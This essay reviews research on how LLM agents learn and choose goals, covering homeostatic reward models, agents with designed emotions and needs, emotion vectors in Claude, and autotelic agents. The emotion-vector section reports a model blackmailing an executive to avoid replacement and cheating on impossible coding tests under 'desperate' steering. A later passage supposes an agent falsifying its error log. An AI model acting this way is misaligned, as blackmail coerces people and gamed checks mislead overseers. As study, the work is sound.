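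The contrast with Hoarder is the most informative result, because both methods had the same source of ideas and the same reliability checks. It suggests that keeping everything that works can badly harm a continual learner. Voyager, the *Minecraft* agent with a skill library, roughly follows Hoarder's rule, since it saves every program that passes its check. The result for Motif is much weaker evidence about intrinsic rewards in general, because Motif's language model had no description of the task and its preferences were no better than chance.

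It is less clear that representational empowerment is responsible for these results. In the grid worlds, the curator scores a rule by how many more goals it allows the agent to reach, minus a penalty for storing it. Someone could devise that score from common sense about useful tools, without any information theory. Hoarder had no selection rule, so the comparison shows that selecting for usefulness helps, but not that this formula is better than another. The flask simulations did compare several formulas, but their learners chose among only three fixed levels of detail. Dai and colleagues call the grid-world results preliminary.

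The score also depends on which goals the language model proposes. One set of new BabyAI levels required the agent to put one object next to another, and then to do the same with a second pair. During training, the language model had proposed only goals that involved a single object or the agent itself. A rule about what "next to" means would not have unlocked any of those goals, so the curator had no basis for keeping it. Every method succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time on these levels.

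## Emotion and need as guides to learning

The sceptics mention emotion as well as curiosity in their first premise. Curiosity depends on what a learner already knows, whereas emotion and bodily need depend on how the learner is faring. Both emotion and need affect learning in animals.

### What emotion does for a learning animal

Emotional events are remembered more accurately, vividly and persistently than neutral ones, according to *Memory and motivational/emotional processes* (Gasbarri and Tomaz, 2012). This is useful because an animal that remembers where a predator attacked can avoid the place. *A vagal route to memory*, a review of research on the vagus nerve, describes emotions as tags that mark what matters for survival. The tag is present when the event happens, before the animal could know whether the memory will be useful. An LLM-based agent that has to choose which notes to keep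 must also do so before it is clear which ones will be useful.

*The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* (Tyng, Amin and colleagues, 2017) explains that emotion also directs attention and prompts action, though it can impair learning as well as improve it. Desire, happiness, grief and fear can be equally intense and still lead people to notice and remember different things. *Motivation Matters* attributes this partly to whether people are still pursuing a goal or have already reached it.

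Need affects persistence too. In some experiments, a rat must press a lever more times for each portion of food than for the last, and hungrier rats keep pressing for longer before they give up.

A system could mark events, shift attention and persist without feeling anything, and the evidence below doesn't settle whether any machine has feelings.

### Need as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formal model of how need creates value. An animal's internal state H consists of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and temperature. Each has a set point h*, its ideal level. The drive is the distance from the set points:

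D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome that changes the state by K is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the gaps grow. For example, if energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the gap. Under these assumptions, the table compares the value of a meal that adds 2 units of energy with a task score that gives 1 point for every meal.

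| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 1 |

The same meal is worth five times as much to the hungry agent as to the agent at 8, and it is a punishment for an agent that is already full. An agent trained on the task score would have the same incentive to eat in every row. A curiosity reward also changes with the learner's state, but it disappears once there is nothing more to learn, while food becomes valuable again whenever the agent gets hungry.

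One need can also reduce the value of satisfying another. If the agent at 4 is equally short of water, its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9. The meal lowers it to √(4⁴ + 6⁴), or about 39.4, so the meal is now worth only 11.5. This fits experiments in which one strong need weakens an animal's interest in satisfying another.

A reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from r, so hunger affects what the agent learns as well as what it does next. An action that leads to food earns a larger reward when the agent is hungry than when it is full. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same idea to animals' appetite for salt.

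Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body stable, provided it discounts the future. In discrete time steps, with γ as the discount factor, the total reward is

Σ γᵗ (D_t − D_{t+1}) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ D_{t+1}

The agent can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can raise the total only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, the intermediate gains and losses cancel out, and the total depends only on the first and last drives. An agent that starved for a week and then ate its fill would get the same total as one that ate every day.

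The model also explains how animals prepare for a need that hasn't arisen yet. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the signal came without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up at the signal led to smaller deviations from its normal temperature later.

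An animal's reward is only an estimate of how much its need will fall. Thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals base this estimate on taste and other sensations in the mouth. This would explain why animals like saccharine, which tastes like food but contains no calories.

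### Emotional language

Language models say they are happy to help and sorry for their mistakes, as Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out. The shop's agent might have apologised when the finance manager complained about the sales report. The apology would then be in the context and could affect the rest of the session, perhaps by making the next answer more cautious.

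The apology would do little for later sessions. If the agent saved it along with the rule about cents, deleting the apology wouldn't make the April report any worse. If the agent saved only the apology, it would probably repeat the mistake. Emotional language can accompany learning, but it doesn't show that the agent has marked an event as worth remembering.

### Adding desires and emotions to an agent

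Several researchers have given agents an explicit emotional state. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) added an emotion, closeness to other characters, and basic needs such as hunger and energy to the simulated villagers from *Generative Agents*. The villagers adjusted their activities and conversations accordingly.

*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent called D2A. It has 11 desires, each with a score from 0 to 10 that falls at random as time passes. The designers write a profile that sets the level the character expects for each desire. The program turns the scores into text for the language model, which proposes several activities and selects one. After the activity, the model scores the desires again.

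The gap between a score and its expected level resembles drive, but D2A uses it to choose the next activity, not to train anything. Mikeda and Goertzel object that D2A's desires come from text prompts instead of persistent needs, and that nothing in the design learns from the result of an action. The first objection is a little unfair, since the scores carry over from one step to the next. A better objection is that the language model rates its own success. Soup raises an animal's blood sugar regardless of what the animal thinks, but in D2A the language model sets how much the soup reduces hunger.

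*Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (Ma, Xue et al., 2025) avoids this by calculating emotion from the agent's circumstances. Its agents are food-delivery riders in a simulated city. A rider's pleasure is proportional to the change in income, arousal is proportional to the change in stamina, and dominance depends on income rank. A marked change of emotion triggers a review of the rider's desires, and the program rewrites the prompt to match, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For example, if income is steady but stamina is low, health becomes the main desire.

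In a simulation with six riders over 30 days, Ma and colleagues' riders accepted fewer orders than riders built in other ways, which tended to pursue income even when this depleted their stamina. Ma and colleagues also report that income and happiness moved together more closely for their riders. By their measure, the distance between the two curves was 265 for their riders, 274 for riders trained by reinforcement learning, and 326 for riders run by GPT-4o alone. The difference between 265 and 274 is small, and some agreement between income and happiness is unsurprising because the program calculates pleasure from income.

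The riders' emotions can affect later decisions through memory. The program stores each decision with the reasons for it, then filters these records by their similarity to predefined emotional categories, how much emotion influenced the decision, and their age. This is close to how emotion tags memories in animals. But the experiments didn't compare riders with and without this filter, so they don't show that it helped the riders learn.

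Mikeda and Goertzel's own design, in which the agent keeps needs such as competence and affiliation with the user within bounds, gives emotion a more definite role in learning. The urge to act on need i is

uᵢ = ωᵢ · φ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

where tᵢ is the target, nᵢ is the current level, ωᵢ is the need's importance, and φ is a curve that can stay low for small gaps and rise sharply for large ones. The needs also set six "modulators", including one for how firmly the agent sticks to its current goal, so they affect persistence as hunger does in rats.

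The design separates feelings from emotions. A feeling, such as concern, summarises the agent's needs and modulators before it acts. An emotion is a label the agent gives the outcome afterwards, by comparing the actual change in its needs with the change it expected. The agent then uses that label to update its memory and habits. After the complaint about the sales report, the shop's agent would register a lack of competence and a feeling of concern. If checking a receipt solved the problem, the emotion would strengthen the habit of checking receipts in similar situations.

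Mikeda and Goertzel present this as a design with part of the mathematics worked out, not a finished system, so they report no measured gains. The agent would also need to tell reliably from a conversation whether its needs had been met. If a language model made that judgement, the problem with D2A's soup would return.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

A model may also have emotion-like states that nobody added deliberately. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion. The instructions forbade it to name the emotion or use a synonym. They then recorded the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads, and calculated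 a vector for each emotion:

v(emotion) = average activation on its stories − average across all emotions

They also removed patterns that explained much of the variation in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to wording. Changing one digit in a user's message, so that the user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol rather than 1,000, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

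The stories are weaker evidence than they look, because their vocabulary alone can often reveal the emotion. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the story test for 12 emotions without using a language model's activations. He used different stories, written by a smaller model following the same instructions, and represented each one by the average of fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together. A simple classifier picked the right emotion from this average 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest suggests desperation through its vocabulary, even if that word never appears. Barenholtz accepts that his method can't test the Tylenol result or the effects of changing a model's activations.

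**Changing the activations.** Sofroniew and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of an emotion vector to the activations while the model runs:

a′ = a + s · A · v

Here v is the vector scaled to length 1, A is the typical size of an activation at that layer, and s is the strength.

Researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used the choices to rate each activity, as chess federations rate players. Steering the model toward "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering it toward "hostile" lowered the rating by 303.

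In another test, the model played an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering towards "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0. The test used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often.

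They also gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Across seven tasks, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they suppressed "desperate" (at a strength of −0.1) and about 70 per cent of the time when they amplified it (at +0.1). In one task it had to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. With "desperate" at +0.05 it always cheated, using a formula that worked for the test lists but not for others. Nothing in its writing sounded desperate, so emotional language is a poor guide to these states.

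Steering shows that the vectors can cause behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model has emotions in a fuller sense. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, interprets the study as evidence for emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". The model uses the same vectors for its own replies, the user's messages and fictional characters. It has no body, and the study leaves open whether the model feels anything.

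The vectors also fluctuate much faster than human moods. Someone who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training examples. A lasting state could still exist in a form that the method missed, and the model can look back at emotional passages in its context.

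### What lasts after the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's behavior during steering but did not measure what it learned. With frozen weights, an emotion-like state could affect later sessions only through the agent's notes or file edits. This could be important because an agent in a desperate state might find a trick that passes the tests and save it as a useful technique. Researchers could test this by steering an agent while it works and writes notes, then turning the steering off and measuring how much the agent improves on later tasks.

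Emotional states could have a stronger effect during training. In transcripts from Sonnet 4.5's reinforcement learning, the "frustrated" vector was active when a program's controls didn't respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector was active when the data was inconsistent. If such a state makes cheating more likely and the cheat earns a reward, training will make cheating more likely still. The emotion would then influence learning by changing what the model tries, though the reward would still depend only on the result.

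Training affects the states. After the base model was trained to be an assistant, vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" were more active just before its replies, while "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active.

### Could a designed need do the same job?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that nothing is at stake for the agent, because a low score in D2A only changes the text in a prompt, whereas a rat whose blood sugar falls too far will die.

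One reply is that Keramati and Gutkin's formulas work for any variable with a set point. Their own agents were simulations, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach to artificial agents with simulated nutritional needs. The shop's engineers could use the number of errors their agent makes in a week as the variable, with a set point of zero. If the drive is the square of that number, a lesson that prevents two errors a week is worth 25 − 9 = 16 when the agent makes five errors a week, but only 4 when it makes two. The agent would therefore have more reason to review its notes after a bad week. With a fixed score for each error avoided, the lesson would be worth the same in both cases.

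An agent might cheat by changing the record of its errors instead of making fewer. Animals do something similar when they eat saccharin, which tastes good but doesn't nourish them. Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating in much the same way, by adding a bonus for very tasty food that keeps the agent eating past its set point. But an animal that ate only saccharin would starve, while an agent whose errors are just a number in a file faces no such check.

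Engineers could tie an agent's need to a resource that the agent actually uses up, such as a robot's battery or a computing budget. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a coding session with a limited token budget, in which the "desperate" vector became more active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Reaching the limit could have left the job unfinished, but it would not have damaged the model, and the people who set the limit could raise it.

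A designed need could therefore guide learning much as hunger does, and tying it to a real resource would make it harder for the agent to cheat. Even so, running short might not matter to the agent, since that may depend on whether it can feel anything. Engineers also have a practical reason to be cautious, because if pressing needs put an agent into the state that Sofroniew and colleagues produced by steering, it might learn what it needs faster but also be more willing to cheat to get it.

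## Agents that choose their own goals

A curiosity bonus or a designed need makes some actions more rewarding than others, but an agent can respond to either without having a goal. An agent that seeks surprise, for example, may not be trying to bring about any particular outcome. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) proposed the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and train themselves to reach them.

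### The autotelic loop

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair

g = (z_g, R_g)

where z_g is a compact description, such as a sentence or a target position, and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. For the goal "put the red cube on the table", R_g might return 1 when the cube is on the table and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy takes z_g as an extra input, so one network can learn to pursue many goals. In most reinforcement learning, engineers write both the goals and the functions that score them. An autotelic agent does at least some of this itself, in a loop:

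1. Generate a candidate goal.
2. Estimate how much the agent would learn from trying it.
3. Attempt it.
4. Judge whether the attempt succeeded.
5. Update the policy so that success becomes more likely.
6. Revise the set of goals, usually by adding harder ones.

Suppose the online shop gives its agent a copy of the database and a weekend with no reports to write. The agent sets itself the goal of matching refunds to bank payments, which it has recently been getting better at. It tries, then checks the totals and finds that they don't agree. It can still learn through hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a success at another. If its query happened to list every refund that lacks an order number, the agent can train on the attempt as if that had been the goal. Once it can match refunds reliably, it might add the goal of finding refunds that the shop paid twice.

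Colas and colleagues call any system that selects its own goals autotelic, even if engineers wrote the list of goals and the tests for success. One of their examples is Agent57, a program for playing Atari video games, which chooses at the start of each game how to weigh intrinsic against external reward. Its developers didn't describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues say that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we treat the component that makes the choice as part of the agent. A system can therefore become autotelic without any change to its code, so we can't use the label to determine whose goals the system pursues.

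### What a language model can supply

Many autotelic agents pursued goals such as moving a block to a target position or reaching a point in a maze. Language allows more general goals, such as growing any blue object, and an agent can make new goals by recombining words. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) discussed how such agents might explore text-based worlds, working up from easy goals to harder ones.

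Various systems have since used language models for each step of the loop. In Voyager, a 2023 *Minecraft* agent, GPT-4 proposed tasks, wrote programs for them and judged the results. GLAM, from the same year, used a language model as the policy and trained its weights by reinforcement learning. According to *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), agents of this kind generalised well across tasks but had no way to choose among a very large number of goals. In 2024, ACES used a language model to generate varied and difficult programming puzzles, and OMNI-EPIC used one to judge which new problems would be interesting.

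That last use assumes that models have absorbed people's sense of what is worth doing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) was the first proper test of this assumption, directly comparing how models and people select goals.

### Predicting one's own progress

When there are many goals, it is hard to estimate what the agent would learn from each. Testing the agent on all of them at intervals would show which success rates had changed, but with 25,000 goals, even one attempt at each after every 1,000 training episodes would take 25 times as many episodes as the training. Recording results only for the goals the agent practises would avoid these tests but give no information about the rest. MAGELLAN trains a language model to predict the agent's success from the text of the goal, so a result on one goal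 also changes the predictions for similar ones.

Gaven and colleagues ran their experiments in Little-Zoo, a simulated world described entirely in text. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects. Given "Grow lion" with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, the agent has to water the seed, give the plant to the cow and give the grown cow to the lion, which takes at least ten actions. If the water is missing, the goal is impossible, but the agent has to work that out for itself. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80 per cent were impossible. Another 16 per cent only required picking something up, 3.2 per cent involved growing a plant, 0.7 per cent a herbivore and 0.1 per cent a carnivore.

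The agent was Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million weights. Reinforcement learning trained it to act, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A second copy, with its own trainable additions, learned to predict the probability of success, C(g), from the outcomes of the latest 5,000 episodes. The value of practising a goal was the absolute change in that prediction:

value of g = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

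where C_earlier uses the predictor's weights from about 100 updates before. Suppose the prediction for growing a lion has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, while the prediction for picking up a rabbit has gone from 0.97 to 0.98. The values are 0.3 and 0.01, so the agent practises the lion goal 30 times as often. An impossible goal that stays at 0 has no value. If the agent starts to forget how to pick things up and that prediction falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the value of the goal rises to 0.25 and the agent goes back to practising it. This is useful for a continual learner, because it directs practice towards abilities that are slipping.

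Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, keeping a separate record for each goal, and keeping records for expert-defined groups of goals. They ran each method eight times for 500,000 episodes. Of the methods that did not use expert-defined groups, only MAGELLAN produced agents that reached 90 per cent success on all four kinds of possible goal. Agents that kept a separate record for each goal never mastered the goals involving carnivores.

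The agent learned faster with expert groups than with MAGELLAN, but the groups gave it a lot of help. One group contained all the impossible goals, so the agent could easily avoid them. With every method that tracked progress, the agent kept choosing 20 per cent of its goals at random, to find new ones worth practising. A random choice fell on a carnivore goal one time in five with the five expert groups, but about one time in a thousand with MAGELLAN.

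The researchers also checked how well each method predicted the agent's success on goals not used in training. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

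The 0.00 is misleading because the method with separate records predicts 0 for any new goal. That happened to be right for carnivores, since those agents never learned to grow one. The predictions for new carnivore goals were too high with both MAGELLAN and the method with expert groups.

In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones partway through training. If the agent was in the middle of learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as similar and continued about as well as the method with expert groups. If the agent was no longer making progress on any goal, the method with expert groups found new goals to learn sooner than MAGELLAN did.

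The predictor worked well only when training could change its representation of the goals. When Gaven and colleagues froze that part of the model, the agents got no further than growing plants. After normal training, the model had grouped similar goals together and had sorted many impossible ones by the missing object.

In MAGELLAN, the agent trains on goals it chooses, and the resulting changes to its weights affect what it chooses next. However, it selects goals from a list that the researchers generated, and the simulation determines whether it succeeds. Gaven and colleagues also warn against applying results from a small model in a controlled world to open-ended learning in the real one.

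### Agents with no task

A much simpler approach is to give a language model some tools, tell it to choose its own tasks and leave its weights unchanged. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built such an agent from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. Before each run, the model wrote itself a task. It could read and write files, including a file of memories from earlier runs, and its instructions encouraged curiosity.

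The agent could propose tasks, solve them and reuse what it had stored. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in training data. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. If it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it set itself the task again. The researchers could steer it towards more novel tasks, but the effect soon wore off because it didn't save their advice.

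It also failed to recognise itself in the code that ran it, though it could find that code and answer questions about "the agent" in it. The study is qualitative and used one small model, so it is better evidence of how such agents can fail than of how often they do.

Larger models behaved differently. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the program restarted it with its message history and a database of memories. The model could also message a human operator, who could reply but not start a conversation. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

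| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one project, o3 studied how ants find routes and devised an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark paths to avoid. It spent the remaining cycles analysing the mathematics, writing a simulation and finding four bugs by reading the code, because it couldn't run it. In one of the self-experiments, Gemini wrongly predicted the first thing it would do in the next cycle.

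GPT-5, o3 and Opus were strikingly consistent, but three runs per model is a small sample. Szeider also used low temperature settings, which make outputs less varied and may explain some of the consistency. The agents also had some direction. In the prompt, they were told that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but also that they were agents for "continuous exploration" and should choose what to explore. In the Gemini run, the operator explained that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, which may have encouraged the agent to investigate itself.

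### Newer and larger studies

A much larger study, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), found far less activity. It tested ten models, most of them small or from 2025, in simulated public-service offices whose files contained unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision. In 1,800 runs the prompt let the agent choose what to do, for example by saying only "Do what you want." The agents read the office's records in 96.9 per cent of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. When the prompt asked for a summary of the files, agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs.

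Having real work nearby made little difference, because the same models were almost as productive (16 per cent) in a nearly empty folder. Most did no better when pointed to the files and asked to see what needed doing. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dealt with some of the unfinished work in 87 per cent of its runs but wrote something that contradicted the records in 35 per cent.

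Both studies used Claude Sonnet 4. All three of its runs for Szeider turned into long inquiries, but only 32 per cent of its open-ended runs in Kozachek and Srivastava's simulated offices produced anything. Szeider's program required a reflection and a plan in every cycle and counted text as activity, which probably explains much of the difference. The office agents also had no way to ask a question. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, and the researchers had to record this as inaction.

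*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that an agent can learn from goals it chose under a prompt. The researchers put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Each agent could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw a few objects. Every hour the program reset the island and cleared the agent's context, leaving only its files. The instructions did not name an activity, but one file described the agent as curious and easily bored, so the researchers supplied some of its disposition.

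The agents climbed hills, built towers, spelled their names in blocks and tested how throwing worked. One drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time to see which shapes it had already made. Another celebrated a record of 50 juggling catches, then noticed that the blocks had never really left its hands, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. That agent carried out much of the autotelic loop by setting the goal, judging the result and raising the standard.

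The researchers then gave these agents one-hour tasks and compared them with new agents with empty memories. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 new ones. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for new ones. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

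The weights were the same in both groups, so the difference came from the files. The island starts with only enough blocks for two towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from one agent's files, it built two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks didn't change. When they deleted another agent's false belief that it had to throw blocks into place, that agent built taller towers.

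This shows that the agents learned from activities they had chosen, but not that choosing them helped. Cloos and colleagues didn't compare them with agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned exercises, which might have learned just as much. MAGELLAN's comparison with random goals is better evidence that choosing goals well helps agents learn.

Results from long deployments are similarly hard to interpret. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents ran on a chat server and came to send more spontaneous messages than replies. The researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a late reply counts as spontaneous, and the spontaneous share can rise simply because people write less often. The agents' concerns also grew more distinct from one another, which is harder to explain as an effect of how messages were counted.

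### Do models choose goals as people do?

Molinaro and colleagues gave 175 people and five language models a game about brewing six potions, each with a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a certain order. After some practice, players had 144 turns, each time choosing a potion, trying a recipe and learning whether it worked. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions. The game is a reasonable test of intrinsic motivation because nobody had told the players to learn every recipe, and people received nothing extra for doing so.

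The researchers measured the variety of each player's choices as the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of turns spent on each potion. Scores range from 0, for a player who always chose the same potion, to ln 6 (about 1.79), for one who divided the turns equally among all six. They ran each text-based model 50 times and later let GPT-5.4 play the original game through a web browser.

| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in surprise test | Chose the same potion again | Entropy |
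|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4 in a browser | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and repeated it. Its median test score was 0.17, the score a player would get by knowing one of the six potions. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, which seems harsh because the instructions didn't ask for more, but people had the same freedom and kept trying new potions. GPT-5 behaved more like an agent that follows external reward and keeps repeating a sales total it has already mastered.

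Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept choosing the first potion on the list, even though it rarely got the recipe right. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, varied its choices but learned little. Gemini behaved most like people, though it learned the six recipes better than they did and its runs varied less than theirs.

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't make GPT-5 explore more. Its accuracy during free choice rose to 0.99, but its entropy fell to 0.04. Telling models to act like student volunteers also had little effect. In a second game, players had to decide when to give up on a goal that was no longer worth pursuing. People tended to persist too long, and GPT-5 persisted even longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed goals in only 10 of 40 runs.

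These results count against using a language model as a ready-made judge of what is worth learning, at least for the models in the study. The varied activities of Opus 4.7 on the island suggest that the results may not hold for the latest models, but the island offered far more to do than six potions, and that agent had a file describing it as curious.

### Generating, preferring and being changed

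An agent can generate a goal without preferring it to the alternatives, and it can pursue a goal without changing as a result. Nachkov and colleagues' agent came up with the idea for a leap-year checker, but a different prompt might easily have led to another program.

A preference should at least stay the same when details unrelated to the goal change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choice of potion fails this test. When the researchers changed which potion came first, the model's favourite changed too, so its preference was for a position on the list rather than a particular potion. GPT-5's three projects for Szeider suggest a more general preference for a kind of activity, whatever the subject.

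An agent told to do what it likes is following an instruction, but the instruction doesn't determine which goal it picks, just as a manager who gives an employee the afternoon off doesn't decide how the employee spends it. A more serious problem is that prompts usually do more than give permission. They may describe the agent as an explorer, for example, which could influence its choice. When Kozachek and Srivastava varied the prompt, they found larger differences between models than between prompts, which suggests that the choices depend a good deal on the model. An agent that keeps notes may also change as a result of what it chooses, as the agents on the island did.

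An agent that invents subgoals for an assigned task is a weaker case. While working on a sales report, the shop's agent may decide on its own to check a receipt. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes the same point about systems for scientific discovery, which choose what to examine next but work within a problem that people have set. To test whether the agent prefers the subgoal for its own sake, the shop could cancel the report. If the agent then stops checking the receipt, the check was only a means to an end. The agent may still have learned something lasting from it, such as the rule about cents, so an agent can be changed by a goal it doesn't prefer for its own sake.

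MAGELLAN's designers supplied the list of goals and made the agent favour those on which its performance was changing. The agent's own record then determined when it practised a particular goal, such as growing plants, so two copies with different records would choose differently. Whether such a goal could be the agent's own depends on how much its origin matters. But pursuing goals changes this agent more deeply than it changes any of the prompted agents, because it alters the weights that produce its actions and, through the predictor, its later choices.

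## What makes an agent goal-directed

Goal-directedness concerns how an agent pursues a goal, so an agent can have it even when somebody else wrote the goal. Writing down a goal isn't enough, because the agent may then ignore it. Researchers disagree about what goal-directedness consists of and whether anyone can measure it.

### Three accounts and four cases

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in saying that a system has a goal if treating it as though it pursued that goal helps us predict what it will do. He calls this way of treating a system the intentional stance. On causal accounts, a goal-directed system would act differently if its actions had different effects. On representational accounts, the system has to represent an outcome internally, and that representation has to guide what it does.

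The table applies all three to a thermostat, a chess program, a sleepwalker walking to the kettle, and the online shop's agent following a written plan to add up the orders table and divide the sum by 100.

| System | Does a goal help predict it? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Does a represented outcome guide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but so does its wiring | No | Perhaps the setting on its dial |
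| Chess program | Yes, far better than reading its code | Yes, if it has the new rules | Yes, if it compares future positions |
| Sleepwalker | To some extent | Probably not | Hard to tell |
| Agent with a plan | Yes, but so does the plan | Depends on the agent | The plan may or may not guide it |

A thermostat would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if an electrician rewired it so that switching on the heater cooled the room. This suggests that the thermostat has no goal, even though its dial setting represents a temperature and controls the switch. A defender of the representational account could reply that the thermostat does not represent how its actions lead to that temperature.

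The causal account can also distinguish two chess programs that play identical moves. Suppose the rules change so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A program that searches through future positions would play differently once it had the new rules, but one that replays memorised games would carry on as before.

A sleepwalker may be acting from habit rather than pursuing a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes habitual behaviour as automatic and fairly insensitive to the value of its results. If someone moved the kettle from its usual place, a sleepwalker acting from habit would still reach for it there, whereas a person who was awake would look for it.

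The shop can test its agent in the same way. In June its engineers convert the orders table from cents to dollars and note the change in the table's description. An agent whose goal is the correct total should stop dividing by 100, even if its plan includes that step. This test is more informative than the agent's own description of its goal, which it may be repeating from the prompt.

### How much a goal helps with prediction

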